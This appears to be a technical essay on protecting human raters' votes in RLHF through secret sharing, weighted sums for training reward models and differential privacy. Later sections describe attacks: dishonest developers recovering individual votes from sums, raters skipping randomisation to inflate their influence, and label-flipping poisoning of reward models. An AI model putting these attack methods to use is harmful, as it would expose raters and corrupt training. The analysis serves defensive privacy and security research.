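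Encoding the vote as a unit vector helps here, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fail. But the basic sketch then publishes 2r_k², from which the servers can work out the option, so they also need the hidden random multiplier. Where possible, they should tell the developer only how many votes were rejected, not which ones.

With two servers, either one can make any vote fail by publishing a wrong number, and an outsider can't tell which of them did it, so a rejection doesn't prove that the rater or the software did anything wrong. In SCIF, a rejection does point to a problem on the rater's side, as long as fewer than a third of the servers are dishonest.

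With two servers, the protocol would need an added appeal procedure. The servers could sign a receipt for each share, and the rater's device could keep a copy of what it sent. If votes kept failing, the device would first submit a test vote whose content everyone knows. If that failed too, the servers could combine their shares and look for the bug without exposing anyone's opinion. If test votes passed but real ones still failed, the rater could give up the secrecy of one rejected vote and show its shares and receipts to an arbiter. The servers would hand over their random numbers and messages for that vote, and the arbiter would repeat the arithmetic to find who had made the mistake. The servers should hand these over only after voting has closed or they have changed their key, because otherwise the next rater could use the key to cheat. A developer who withholds pay for rejected votes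 would need such a procedure, since honest raters could otherwise lose wages because of a faulty or dishonest server.

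## Training a reward model from totals

Once the servers have rejected malformed votes, the developer receives totals. Whether it can train a reward model on them depends on how many people judged each comparison and how much of the model it wants to train.

### Several raters per comparison

When many raters judge the same pair, the developer needs only the counts. Let d be the reward model's score for B minus its score for A, and suppose that k of n raters choose B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for this pair is

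$$-k \log \sigma(d) - (n-k) \log \sigma(-d)$$

The individual votes don't appear in this formula, so a developer who could read them all would fit the same model. If 80 of 100 raters choose B, the best-fitting gap is log(80/20), or about 1.39, regardless of which 80 raters chose it.

When raters compare several responses to the same prompt in pairs and each response has its own score, the developer needs even less information. The scores depend on the results only through each response's total number of wins, a property that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces to a 1963 paper by Bühlmann and Huber. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each. Reversing all three results still leaves every response with one win, and the Bradley-Terry model gives both outcomes the same probability. The servers could therefore release only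 each response's win total, as long as the developer knows how often each pair was compared.

If the vote is unanimous, with all five raters choosing B, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, so no finite gap is best. This would happen even if the individual votes were visible. Hamilton and colleagues show that the best scores are finite only when, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one from the other group. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the same problem for versions of the model that allow ties. The usual remedy, a penalty on large scores, works as well with totals as with individual votes.

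The developer does lose any sign of who agrees with whom. Suppose 100 raters split evenly on each of two comparisons. The same 50 people may have chosen the more traditional answer both times, or the two choices may be unrelated. The totals are 50 to 50 either way, but in the first case the developer might want two reward models instead of one. Raters could answer both comparisons with a single unit vector that has an entry for each of the four combinations, and the developer could then see the two camps in the totals. For ten comparisons, however, this vector would need 1,024 entries.

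The servers could also keep separate totals for known groups, such as countries. Each total would then cover fewer votes. For example, ten votes split evenly among five countries leave two per total.

### One rater per comparison

Most RLHF comparisons get a single vote, so the servers have to combine votes from different comparisons. The servers can give each vote a weight that depends on the two responses. A plain count of votes for B would be useless because the choice of which response to call B is arbitrary.

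This works exactly for a reward model whose embedding, the part that turns a response into a list of features, is frozen. The developer trains only the final layer, with weights w. For comparison i, let x_i be the features of B minus the features of A, and let y_i be 1 if the rater chooses B and 0 if the rater chooses A. Chowdhury and colleagues use the same set-up, with x_i public and y_i private. The score gap is w·x_i, and the loss over all comparisons is

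$$L(w) = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log \sigma(w \cdot x_i) + (1-y_i) \log (1 - \sigma(w \cdot x_i)) \right]$$

Two facts about the logistic function simplify this. The difference between log σ(t) and log(1 − σ(t)) is just t, and −log(1 − σ(t)) equals log(1 + eᵗ). Substituting both gives

$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{w \cdot x_i}\right) - w \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i$$

The votes appear only in the second sum, and w is outside that sum, so the developer needs just the total, T = Σ y_i x_i. T has one number per feature, however many votes it includes. With T, the developer can compute the loss and its gradient for any w and train the layer for as many steps as it likes without contacting the servers again.

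*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this for linear models. The result holds for the logistic loss, the squared loss and several others, but not for the standard hinge loss used in support vector machines. Win counts are a special case in which every response has its own feature. T then gives each response's number of wins, apart from a constant that the developer knows.

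Nobody appears to have applied this result to secret-shared preference votes, but doing so is straightforward. Each server multiplies its share of y_i by the public x_i and adds up the results. This is a weighted sum, so the servers don't need to communicate to compute it.

### An example with four comparisons

Suppose the responses have two features, detail and humour. In the first comparison, B is one unit more detailed than A and equally funny, so x₁ is (1, 0). The four raters vote B, B, A and B, and the servers work modulo 101.

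| Comparison | x_i (detail, humour) | Vote y_i | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 64 | 38 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 20 | 82 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | 45 | 56 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | 83 | 19 |
| Weighted sum | | (2, 0) | (91, 83) | (12, 18) |

For detail, server 1 computes 64 + 45 + 83 = 192, which is 91 modulo 101. For humour, it computes 20 + 45 − 83 = −18, which is 83 modulo 101. The developer adds the two servers' results and gets T = (2, 0).

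At the lowest loss the gradient is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i \sigma(w \cdot x_i)\, x_i = T$$

The predicted votes must therefore have the same weighted sum as the real ones. The solution is w ≈ (0.76, −0.76), so this reward model favours detail and penalizes humour. It predicts votes for B with probabilities of 0.68, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.82. The weighted sums are 0.68 + 0.50 + 0.82 = 2 for detail and 0.32 + 0.50 − 0.82 = 0 for humour, as required.

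The votes A, A, B and B would also have given (2, 0), and so the same reward model. Kusaka and colleagues state this as a linear constraint. They make the differences x_i the columns of a matrix Φ and put the labels, or their probabilities, in a vector θ. Two sets of labels lead to the same reward model exactly when they give the same Φθ, which is the sum that the servers compute here. Kusaka and colleagues use this fact to find attacks that flip fewer labels. For privacy, it means that T need not determine the votes, although in this small example the fourth rater must have chosen B.

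### Using the sum in practice

Real features are decimals, so the servers must multiply them by a fixed number, such as 2¹⁶, and round them to integers before using them as weights. A 64-bit prime is easily large enough to hold the sum. Llama-2-7B, one of the models in Kusaka and colleagues' experiments, has 4,096 features, and the HH dataset as they used it has 160,800 comparisons. Each server would do about 660 million multiplications, which should take an ordinary computer a few seconds. It would then send the developer 33 kilobytes.

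The validity checks stay the same. The rater still sends a single hidden bit and cannot control x_i, so an accepted vote adds either x_i or nothing.

A rejected vote adds 0 to the total, as a vote for A does, so it would look like a vote for A. The servers can avoid this by converting their shares so that the hidden votes are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The developer adjusts its formula to match, and a rejected vote then counts as half a vote for each response.

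The developer can test the finished model in the same way. It sends the servers the model's predictions for comparisons left out of training, and they return the number of votes that agree with those predictions. But to drop some comparisons later or switch to another embedding, the developer needs a new sum, and each new sum reveals a little more about the same votes.

This scheme is poorly suited to modeling individual tastes. The rater-specific corrections that Eldagla and colleagues fitted would require a separate sum for each rater. Each sum would reveal one person's preferences, which is close to what the secret sharing was supposed to hide.

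### How good is a frozen embedding?

Freezing the embedding is a real restriction, because developers normally train the whole network. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that fitting a linear layer to the final embeddings is less common in open software. According to *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), training only the last layer is widely used when computing power or data is scarce, or as a baseline before full training.

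*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models that consist of a single linear layer on frozen image and text features. It also warns that a model that predicts preferences more accurately is not always better at picking the best of several responses. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues for using fixed embeddings to save computation, since generating the text already produces them and they leave far fewer parameters to train.

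In *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), a small network trained on embeddings, with extra synthetic examples, outperformed full training on artificially enlarged text data. But that network has more than one layer, so a single weighted sum would not be enough to train it. The developer could imitate such a network by adding fixed combinations of features, such as products of pairs, and still train only one layer. With 4,096 features, there are over eight million such products. If the developer learned a sum for each, it would have far more sums than votes and could usually work out every vote, so it would have to use only a small selection of the products.

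The developer could improve the embedding more safely by first training it on votes that nobody needs to hide, such as public datasets or the choices of its own staff. It would then freeze the embedding and use the hidden votes to train only the last layer. It is an open question whether this would match full training on the hidden votes, but that probably depends on how similar the two sets of votes are.

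### Why the whole network needs more than one sum

If the developer trains the whole network, the score gap is no longer w·x_i but some complicated function d_i(θ) of all the network's parameters θ. The loss still splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{d_i(\theta)}\right) - \sum_i y_i\, d_i(\theta)$$

The votes again appear only in the second sum, but that sum now also depends on the parameters. The part of the gradient that depends on the votes is Σ y_i ∇d_i(θ), where ∇d_i is the direction in which a small change to the parameters widens the gap fastest. For the linear model, ∇d_i is always x_i, but for a full network it changes whenever the parameters do, so every training step requires a new weighted sum of the same votes. *Private Learning with Public Features* (2023) similarly separates the gradient for squared loss into factors that depend only on public features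 and factors that depend on private data.

The servers could keep their shares and compute a new sum at every training step. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea to hide a client's labels from the companies that host a model. To keep either server from seeing a signal g, the client generates large random noise z and sends g + z to one server and g − z to the other. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient, is linear in the signal it starts from, so the client can average the two results to get the true gradient.

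For preference votes, each server would start from its shares instead. These are large random integers, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic would lose the vote in rounding errors. Each server would have to compute ∇d_i separately for every comparison and round it exactly as the other server does. For a network with seven billion parameters, a server would send 56 gigabytes per step. Training only an adapter, a small set of added weights less than 0.1% the size of the network, would reduce this to at most 56 megabytes.

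The worse problem with many rounds is that the developer sees the sums. The votes would stay hidden from the servers, but the developer could usually solve for them, because even an adapter's gradient can contain millions of numbers and a training step may involve only a few dozen votes. Zmushko and colleagues found that even simple clustering can separate examples with different labels, using either the gradients or the trained model's internal activations. Withholding the gradient does not help if the developer receives the updated parameters after each step. With plain gradient descent, it could calculate the gradient from the change in parameters and the step size.

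**Training on shares.** The servers can prevent this by also hiding the gradients and parameters and revealing only the finished model. At the first step, only the votes are secret, because the developer knows the prompts, responses and starting model. But the first update makes the parameters depend on the votes, so from the second step on, the servers have to do nearly all the calculations on shares.

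*SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports figures for full training of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model from 2019, using secure two-party computation on a fast local network. One iteration on texts of 512 tokens takes about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of communication. Backpropagation and parameter updates take 73% of the time. If each iteration covered 32 comparisons, one pass through the Community Alignment dataset would take about seven weeks and seven petabytes of communication, even though RoBERTa-large is far smaller than most current reward models.

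*SecP-Tuning* is about 12 times faster than full training because it adjusts a short learned prompt by trial and error instead of using backpropagation. The data owner computes the loss without encryption at each step. This works when one hospital owns all the data, but in RLHF the votes belong to many raters, and no single party is supposed to see them all.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps everything hidden, including backpropagation, and trains only an adapter in the upper layers. On a sentiment classification task with RoBERTa-large, this was 26 times faster than full training on shares and needed one-seventeenth of the communication. Its accuracy on four tasks was between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training. If the same speed-up applied here, the seven weeks estimated above would become about two days.

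Part of the saving would carry over to preference votes, because the developer could compute the layers below the adapter once, without secret sharing. Most of the remaining overhead comes from functions such as softmax, which are not simple sums and products. The protocol assumes semi-honest parties and a trusted dealer who supplies the random numbers for multiplication, so it offers weaker protection than the vote checks. Xie and colleagues tested it on small classification tasks, and it is unknown whether it would work for a reward model with billions of parameters.

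### Learning from group counts

The developer can also train a whole network without new sums at every step, if it accepts a noisier signal. The servers divide the comparisons into random groups and release one total for each group, such as 11 votes for B among 16 comparisons. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from label proportions. It interests advertisers because some browsers report only how many people bought something after seeing an ad.

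Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, start from the fact that any loss for a two-way label can be written as one term without the label plus the label times another term. This lets them estimate the average loss over individual votes from the group counts alone. Applied to the Bradley–Terry loss, their estimate for a group of k comparisons is

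$$\overline{\log(1+e^{d})} - p\,\bar{d} - (\alpha - p)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i - k\,\bar{d}\right)$$

Here α is the share of votes for B in the group, p is the share in the whole dataset, and a bar means an average over all comparisons. In the example, α is 0.69. If p is 0.5, the last term raises the score gap in all 16 comparisons, including the five in which the rater chose A. These errors cancel over many groups, because comparisons where B is better are more common in groups with many votes for B.

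The network can change freely during training because the counts stay fixed. The groups must stay fixed too. Applebaum and colleagues never reshuffle them between passes through the data, because new groups would gradually reveal more about individual labels.

In their analysis, the number of votes needed to reach a given accuracy from group counts grows in proportion to the group size, and for some simple problems no method can do better. One count is about as useful as one readable vote, so dividing HH's 160,800 votes into groups of 16 would leave the equivalent of about 10,000 readable votes. For a linear model, a weighted sum with 4,096 entries loses nothing, so group counts make sense only when the developer wants to train more than the last layer.

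Applebaum and colleagues tested groups of up to 2,048 on census data, a physics dataset and two image datasets. At 2,048, the networks learned essentially nothing from any of them. For smaller groups, an older method that matches each group's predicted share to the real one had the lowest loss. The new method was better for larger groups on most datasets, and on a stream of advertising data it still beat the alternatives at 2,048. None of the tests involved language models or preference labels, which are noisier than the labels in most image datasets.

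### Other kinds of votes

**Choices among several responses.** If a rater picks one of four responses, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of each response proportional to the exponential of its score. With a frozen embedding, the developer then needs only the sum of the winning responses' features. Each server can compute its share of this sum from its shares of the unit vectors.

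**Ratings.** For a five-point rating, a linear model that predicts the probability of each point needs one weighted sum per point, or 20,480 numbers for 4,096 features. If the developer treats the rating as a number and uses squared loss, one sum is enough. Raters can still send unit vectors, because the servers can turn shares of a unit vector into shares of the number by themselves. Group counts also work for ratings if the servers release the number of votes for each point.

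**Ties.** Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the model allows for ties, which are most likely when the two scores are close. If a vote for B counts as 1, a vote for A as −1 and a tie as 0, the developer needs the weighted sum of these values and the total number of ties, only one more number than before.

In direct preference optimization, a response's score depends on how much more likely the language model is to produce it than the starting version was, so the gap between two responses' scores changes in a complicated way during training. The developer would need either a new weighted sum at every step, as with any full network, or group counts.

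A developer who trains a separate reward model needs the votes only for that step. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses this separation in a system that protects privacy with added noise. The system applies the protection only to reward learning, then uses the finished reward model to rank the language model's responses with no further loss of privacy. Similarly, a developer who has trained a reward model from a weighted sum can keep using it to train the language model without asking the servers for anything more.

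## What the totals reveal about one rater

Even if every server follows the protocol and nobody sees a vote, the developer may be able to work out from the total how someone voted. Secure computation guarantees only that nobody learns more than can be inferred from the total.

### Working back from a total to a vote

In a batch of one, the total is the vote. In a batch of two, either rater can subtract their own vote from the total to get the other's. In a larger batch, a group that cast all the votes but one can find the remaining vote the same way.

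If a batch is unanimous, its total reveals every rater's vote to the developer. For example, a total of (0, 5) from five raters means that each of them chose B. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of preferring B, five raters will all agree about 33% of the time, and ten about 11%. If the better answer is so obvious that each rater has a 95% chance of preferring it, ten will all agree about 60% of the time.

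Two totals that are harmless on their own can also expose a vote if they differ by one rater. Suppose 100 raters give a total of (62, 38). One of them withdraws, the developer asks for the total again, and the servers return (61, 38), which shows that the missing rater chose A. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the developer retrains the model after removing a careless rater.

The weighted sums that can train a reward model's last layer carry the same risk. If the developer drops comparison i and requests a new sum, the result changes by x_i when the rater chose B and stays the same when the rater chose A. Even a single sum can reveal many votes. If three comparisons have weights of 1, 2 and 4, a sum of 5 can only mean that the first and third raters chose B.

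### How much a weighted sum can hold

Each two-way vote holds at most one bit of information, so 100,000 votes hold at most 100,000 bits. In a model with 4,096 features, that is 24.4 bits per feature sum. If the feature differences lie between −1 and 1, and the servers multiply them by 2¹⁶ before rounding, each sum has up to 6.6 billion possible values, or 32.6 bits. Together the sums can hold up to about 134,000 bits, which is more than they would need to determine every vote.

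Some of this room is unusable because sums of many votes cluster around the middle of their range. If the feature differences are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the votes are random, each sum holds about 24.6 bits, which is barely enough. Four more binary digits of precision would add over 16,000 bits across all the sums.

This counting argument shows that the sums could determine all 100,000 votes, but not that anyone could recover them. Real features are correlated, so the sums carry less information than the argument assumes, and different sets of votes might give the same sums. The developer would also have to find the right set among 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, which is a version of the subset-sum problem and hard in general.

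Recovering the votes is much easier when the developer has more equations than unknowns. With 4,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, it can usually solve for every vote with ordinary linear algebra. With 100,000 comparisons, it could ask for sums using 25 different embeddings, which would give it 102,400 equations.

A dishonest developer could also make up the features. If it gave 63 comparisons the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2⁶², it could read all 63 votes from the binary digits of one sum in a 64-bit field. At that rate, 4,096 sums could reveal 258,048 votes. The servers should therefore compute the features themselves, using a model that the developer must name before voting begins.

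### Why a minimum batch size is not enough

The usual first defence is to refuse small batches. Geoghegan and colleagues define the minimum batch size as the number of reports the servers must add up before anyone can collect the total. *DAP-Taskprov* (2026), a companion draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats this number as a privacy parameter that can vary by task.

A minimum of ten would rule out separate totals for most RLHF comparisons, and it wouldn't protect ten raters who all agree. A minimum of 1,000 wouldn't protect a weighted sum with 4,096 entries. A developer could also fill a batch with votes from nine fake accounts, then subtract those votes from the total to learn the tenth. Geoghegan and colleagues list this use of fake identities, called a Sybil attack, among their protocol's security considerations, along with attacks that exploit the choice of reports in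 a batch.

Their protocol forbids overlapping totals by allowing each measurement to be aggregated only once. This rule would stop the developer from asking for a second total without the rater who withdrew. But it would also stop the developer from getting a new weighted sum of the same votes after switching to a better embedding, and the rule doesn't help if raters submit their votes again for a new task.

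Servers can instead withhold any count below a threshold, as in the circuit by Gray and colleagues, but the totals can still reveal one rater's vote. If the threshold is 10 and A's count appears only after one more rater votes, that rater chose A.

### Differential privacy

Batch sizes and thresholds fail because they don't limit how much one vote can affect the result. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise. In the standard definition, which Cho and Sun use, a method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible results,

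$$P(M(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in E) + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The second parameter, δ, allows for a small probability, often one in 100,000, that the protection fails. When only the votes are secret, D and D′ differ in one vote, and the guarantee is called label differential privacy.

Suppose that before seeing the result, the developer thinks a rater is equally likely to have chosen A or B. If δ is 0, the result can raise the developer's confidence in either answer to at most σ(ε), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 3 and 99.97% for ε = 8. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less.

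Changing one vote from A to B lowers A's count by 1 and raises B's by 1. To hide this change, the servers can add noise to each count from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). Moving one count by 1 changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/b). A changed vote moves two counts, so the factor is at most e^(2/b). To keep this within e^ε, b must be 2/ε.

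At ε = 1, b is 2 and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 2.8. This noise will almost never reverse a lead of 62 to 38, but it will reverse a lead of 4 to 1 about 20% of the time. If the vote is a single bit, only one count changes, so b is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4.

If the noise protects each vote at ε = 1, a rater who votes on 200 comparisons has a combined ε of 200, which is practically no protection. Protecting all 200 votes together at ε = 1 requires b = 400, which gives the noise on each count a standard deviation of 566. The noise would then reverse the 62 to 38 lead nearly half the time.

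Normally distributed noise works better here because the amount needed depends on the straight-line distance between the two sets of totals. The 200 changed votes move 400 counts by 1 each, a distance of √400, or 20. With δ at one in 100,000, the usual formula multiplies this distance by about 4.85, giving a standard deviation of 97. That is still far too much noise for comparisons with 100 raters.

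The servers must also enforce the limit of 200, or a rater who cast 400 votes would have only half the intended protection. The IETF's *DAP DP Extensions* (2025), another draft, also ties privacy to limits on contributions. It relies on the servers to reject repeated reports, which requires only one honest server.

**A weighted sum.** Noise is less damaging when the servers combine votes from many comparisons. If each response's features have length at most 1, changing a vote moves the weighted sum by a distance of at most 2. The servers can add normal noise z to the sum T, and the developer then minimises

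$$L(w) - w \cdot z$$

instead of L(w). This is nearly the same as a method by Chowdhury and colleagues, who add a random linear term and a penalty on large weights to the loss. Their proof covers only the exact minimum of that loss. If the servers add the noise to T before releasing it, the guarantee also covers anything the developer later computes from the noisy sum, including a model whose training stopped early.

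For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 10 on each entry. With the 160,800 comparisons in HH and 4,096 features, chance variation in the raters' choices contributes at most about 6 per entry on average. The privacy noise would be larger, but it stays the same as more votes come in, while the variation in the votes grows. The two would be equal at about 416,000 comparisons. Protecting a rater's 200 votes together could require 200 times as much noise, because the votes might all shift the sum in the same direction.

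### Noise from raters or from servers

Raters who don't trust anyone else to add the noise can add it themselves. The standard method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced for sensitive survey questions in 1965. For a two-way vote, the rater's device sends the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. At ε = 1, it sends the true choice 73% of the time, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5%. The developer knows these probabilities, so it can correct the total.

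The correction removes the bias but not the randomness. The next table gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of votes for B, assuming the servers add Laplace noise once.

| | 100 raters, ε = 1 | 10,000 raters, ε = 1 | 100 raters, ε = 0.1 | 10,000 raters, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater adds noise | 9.6 | 96 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Servers add noise once | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14 | 14 |

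With 100 raters and ε = 0.1, the developer learns almost nothing from randomised response, because the typical error is as large as the number of raters.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove the same pattern for linear reward models. With n votes, the extra error from randomised response is proportional to 1/((e^ε − 1)√n). They also prove that, if the features and weights are bounded, no method in which raters randomise their own labels can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Central noise adds an error of only about 1/(εn). Four times as many votes would halve the extra error from randomised response but cut the error from central noise to a quarter. For central noise, their upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor that grows with the number of features.

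Their simulations are consistent with this result. They generated artificial preferences with 3, 5 or 10 features, used between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and repeated each test 100 times. For ε of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, central noise gave smaller errors than randomised response, and both gave larger errors than training without privacy. They describe the simulations as a proof of concept and did not tune the training settings.

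Central noise normally requires a trusted party who sees the data. Secret sharing removes this requirement, which is why Barnes and colleagues call secure computation and differential privacy complementary. Each server can add enough noise to its own sum to protect the raters by itself, so they are still protected if the other server omits its noise or reveals it to the developer. For a two-way count at ε = 1, noise from both servers has a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 1.4 from one, a small increase in exchange for not having to trust either server alone. The noise must be in whole numbers because the shares are.

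The web protocol doesn't provide differential privacy by default. *Differential Privacy Mechanisms for DAP* (Chen, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) describes differential privacy as a stronger property than the protocol was designed to provide, and proposes ways to add it for several common uses. The draft expired in April 2024.

### What private training costs

Most tests of private RLHF use a trusted party or have the raters add noise, but their results give some idea of what to expect from noisy totals.

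Zhang and colleagues' work on user-level privacy protects all of a rater's votes together. The obvious way to do this is to divide ε among the votes. For a rater with 200 votes and a total ε of 1, each vote gets 0.005, and the device sends the true choice 50.125% of the time. The error then grows with the square root of the number of votes per rater, so collecting more votes from the same people makes the model worse. Their lower bound on the error of any user-level private method falls as raters contribute more votes, so a better method might exist.

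The alternative, AUP-RLHF, averages the training gradients of each rater's votes, drops raters whose averages are far from the others, and sets the amount of noise it adds by how closely the rest agree. The error falls with more votes per rater, but its proven upper bound is still higher than the lower bound by a factor equal to the number of features.

The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 raters and 50 labels each, and GPT-4 compared the results with those of the model before RLHF. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so private RLHF had made the model worse. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF raised the win rate of a two-billion-parameter model from 39% to 63%. But an ε of 8 lets an attacker become 99.97% certain of a vote, so the formal guarantee is very weak at the level where training starts to help.

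AUP-RLHF usually needs less noise than a simpler method that limits the size of each rater's gradient. At ε = 3 and 50 labels per rater, its effective noise was 0.46, compared with 1.18 for the simpler method. At ε = 1, the two were about equal, at 2.43 and 2.40. AUP-RLHF would also be hard to combine with secret-shared votes, because the servers would have to compare raters' gradients to find the outliers without seeing them, which takes many multiplications on secret-shared values.

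Cho and Sun instead protect one record at a time, including the prompt and both responses. Their reward model is a linear layer on a frozen two-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 32,000 pairs from HH and tested it on another 8,000, with three runs per setting.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
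| Private direct preference optimization | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The figures show how often each method scored the preferred response higher, so 50% is chance. The first row uses the reward model's scores and the others use the probabilities that the language model assigns to the responses, so the rows aren't entirely comparable. Cho and Sun do not report the same reward model's accuracy without noise, so it is unclear how much the privacy noise lowers accuracy. They suggest that the frozen features limit the model more than the noise does, because accuracy barely changes when ε quadruples.

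These results are encouraging for a noisy weighted sum, which also trains only a linear layer. Protecting only the vote should be easier than protecting the whole record. But the guarantee covers one record, so a rater with 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, would have a combined ε of 33.5 even in the strictest setting.

In simulations with seven features and ε = 1, the advantage of adding noise only to the reward model over private direct preference optimization depended on how strongly training penalised changes to the language model. With a strong penalty and 1,000 comparisons, the reward-model method fell short of the best possible result by 0.024, compared with 0.270 for private direct preference optimization. With a weak penalty and 100 comparisons, the reward-model method did worse, falling short by 0.323 compared with 0.176.

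Cho and Sun also prove that, for d features and n comparisons, their method's shortfall is at most on the order of d/n + d/(n²ε²), where the second term is the shortfall added by privacy. They prove that once n exceeds roughly d/ε, every private method has a worst-case shortfall at least on the order of the larger term. Above that size, no private method can therefore improve on theirs in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. With fewer comparisons, the proven minimum can be lower.

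According to the upper bound, privacy adds little error once n is well above 1/ε². At ε = 1, a small number of comparisons would be enough, but in the HH example above the noise matched the natural variation only at 416,000 comparisons. The difference comes from constants that the bounds leave out. One depends on how widely the features vary in every direction, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that this quantity shrinks as the number of features grows. A developer should therefore estimate the noise for its own features rather than rely on the general formula.

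### Raters who skip the randomisation

Having raters add noise to their votes reduces accuracy. It also means the developer has to magnify every vote to correct for randomised response, including votes from raters who added no noise.

Write a vote for B as 1 and a vote for A as −1. At ε = 1, an honest rater who prefers B sends 1 with probability 0.731 and −1 with probability 0.269, so the average is 0.462. To bring this back to 1, the developer multiplies every report by

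$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

which is 2.16. A rater who skips the randomisation and always sends 1 therefore counts for about 2.2 honest votes. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 20.0, so the same rater counts for 20. By contrast, a rater who lies about the preference but randomises as instructed still counts for only one vote on average.

Suppose 9,500 honest raters split evenly between A and B, and another 500 always send B. Without randomised response, B would appear to have 52.5% of the votes. At ε = 1, the developer would estimate B's share at about 55%. At ε = 0.1, the estimate would be about 100%, so 5% of the raters could make an even split look unanimous.

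Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) prove in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this applies beyond randomised response. In every scheme where raters add their own noise and send a single message, m dishonest raters out of n can shift the estimated average by an amount proportional to m/(εn). Strong local privacy makes each message almost independent of the rater's opinion, so the developer has to treat small changes in the messages as signs of large changes in opinion. Attackers can easily produce such small changes, and no statistical test can reliably distinguish the resulting messages from those of honest raters who mostly prefer B.

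More options make the problem worse. On a seven-option scale, a device can report the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 6) and otherwise report one of the other six at random. A rater who skips the randomization increases the chosen option's lead over each rival by about 5.1 votes at ε = 1 and 68 at ε = 0.1. For long lists of options, Cheu and colleagues show that even under the best schemes, attackers can shift the whole distribution by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of options, and that some popular schemes are much more vulnerable.

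The validity check cannot detect whether a device randomised its vote honestly. A vote for B is (0, 1) whether the rater prefers B and the device kept that choice, the rater prefers A and the device flipped it, or the device never used the randomiser. All three votes are well-formed, and the check tests only the vector's form, not how the device chose it.

Some kinds of noise force the servers to loosen the check. If a device flips each entry of a unit vector independently at random, an honest vote can come out as (1, 1, 0). The servers then have to accept any vector of zeros and ones, so a dishonest rater can vote for several options at once.

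Cheu and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the approved program. The other is to add the noise centrally, using cryptography instead of a trusted party. The servers in a secret-sharing system can already do this. They could also flip each vote themselves, using a hidden random bit f that is 1 with the required probability. The flipped vote is y + f − 2yf, which takes one hidden multiplication per vote. Raters then can't skip the noise, but the total is as inaccurate as with ordinary randomised response, so adding noise to the total is usually better.

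If the servers can't be relied on to add noise, the raters can add it themselves. They need much less than ordinary randomised response requires, because the developer sees only their total. Suppose 10,000 raters each flip their vote with 1% probability. Their combined flips hide any one vote in the total with an ε below 1 and a δ of one in 100,000. To correct for the flips, the developer has to scale up the votes by only 2%, so a rater who skips the randomisation gains almost no extra influence. But this works only in large batches and only if most raters add their noise. A batch of 100 would contain about one flipped vote, which is far too few to hide anyone's vote.

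## Whether the check stops poisoned votes

A developer might hope that a check for malformed votes also stops attackers from steering the reward model. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Poisoning a reward model takes far more influence than an honest rater has.
2. A rater can gain that much influence only by sending malformed votes.
3. The servers reject malformed votes.
4. The check therefore stops poisoning.

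If the servers follow the protocol, they reject malformed votes with a negligible chance of error. But raters can also gain extra influence with valid votes, for example by voting from several accounts or by being the only rater on a comparison. Poisoning also doesn't always require much influence, since in some experiments researchers changed a model's behaviour with fewer votes than one busy rater casts.

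### How far valid votes can move a count

If each rater has one vote on a comparison, an accepted vote adds 1 to one option and 0 to the others. When f raters turn dishonest, they can lower one option's count by at most f and raise another's by at most f. Without the check, a single malformed vote can change the counts by any amount.

Suppose 100 honest raters would split 60 to 40 in favour of A. Ten of them, six who prefer A and four who prefer B, turn dishonest and all vote for B. The result is now 54 to 46. A loses only six votes because the other four dishonest raters would have chosen B anyway. If all ten had preferred A, the result would have been 50 to 50, which is the largest shift ten raters can cause.

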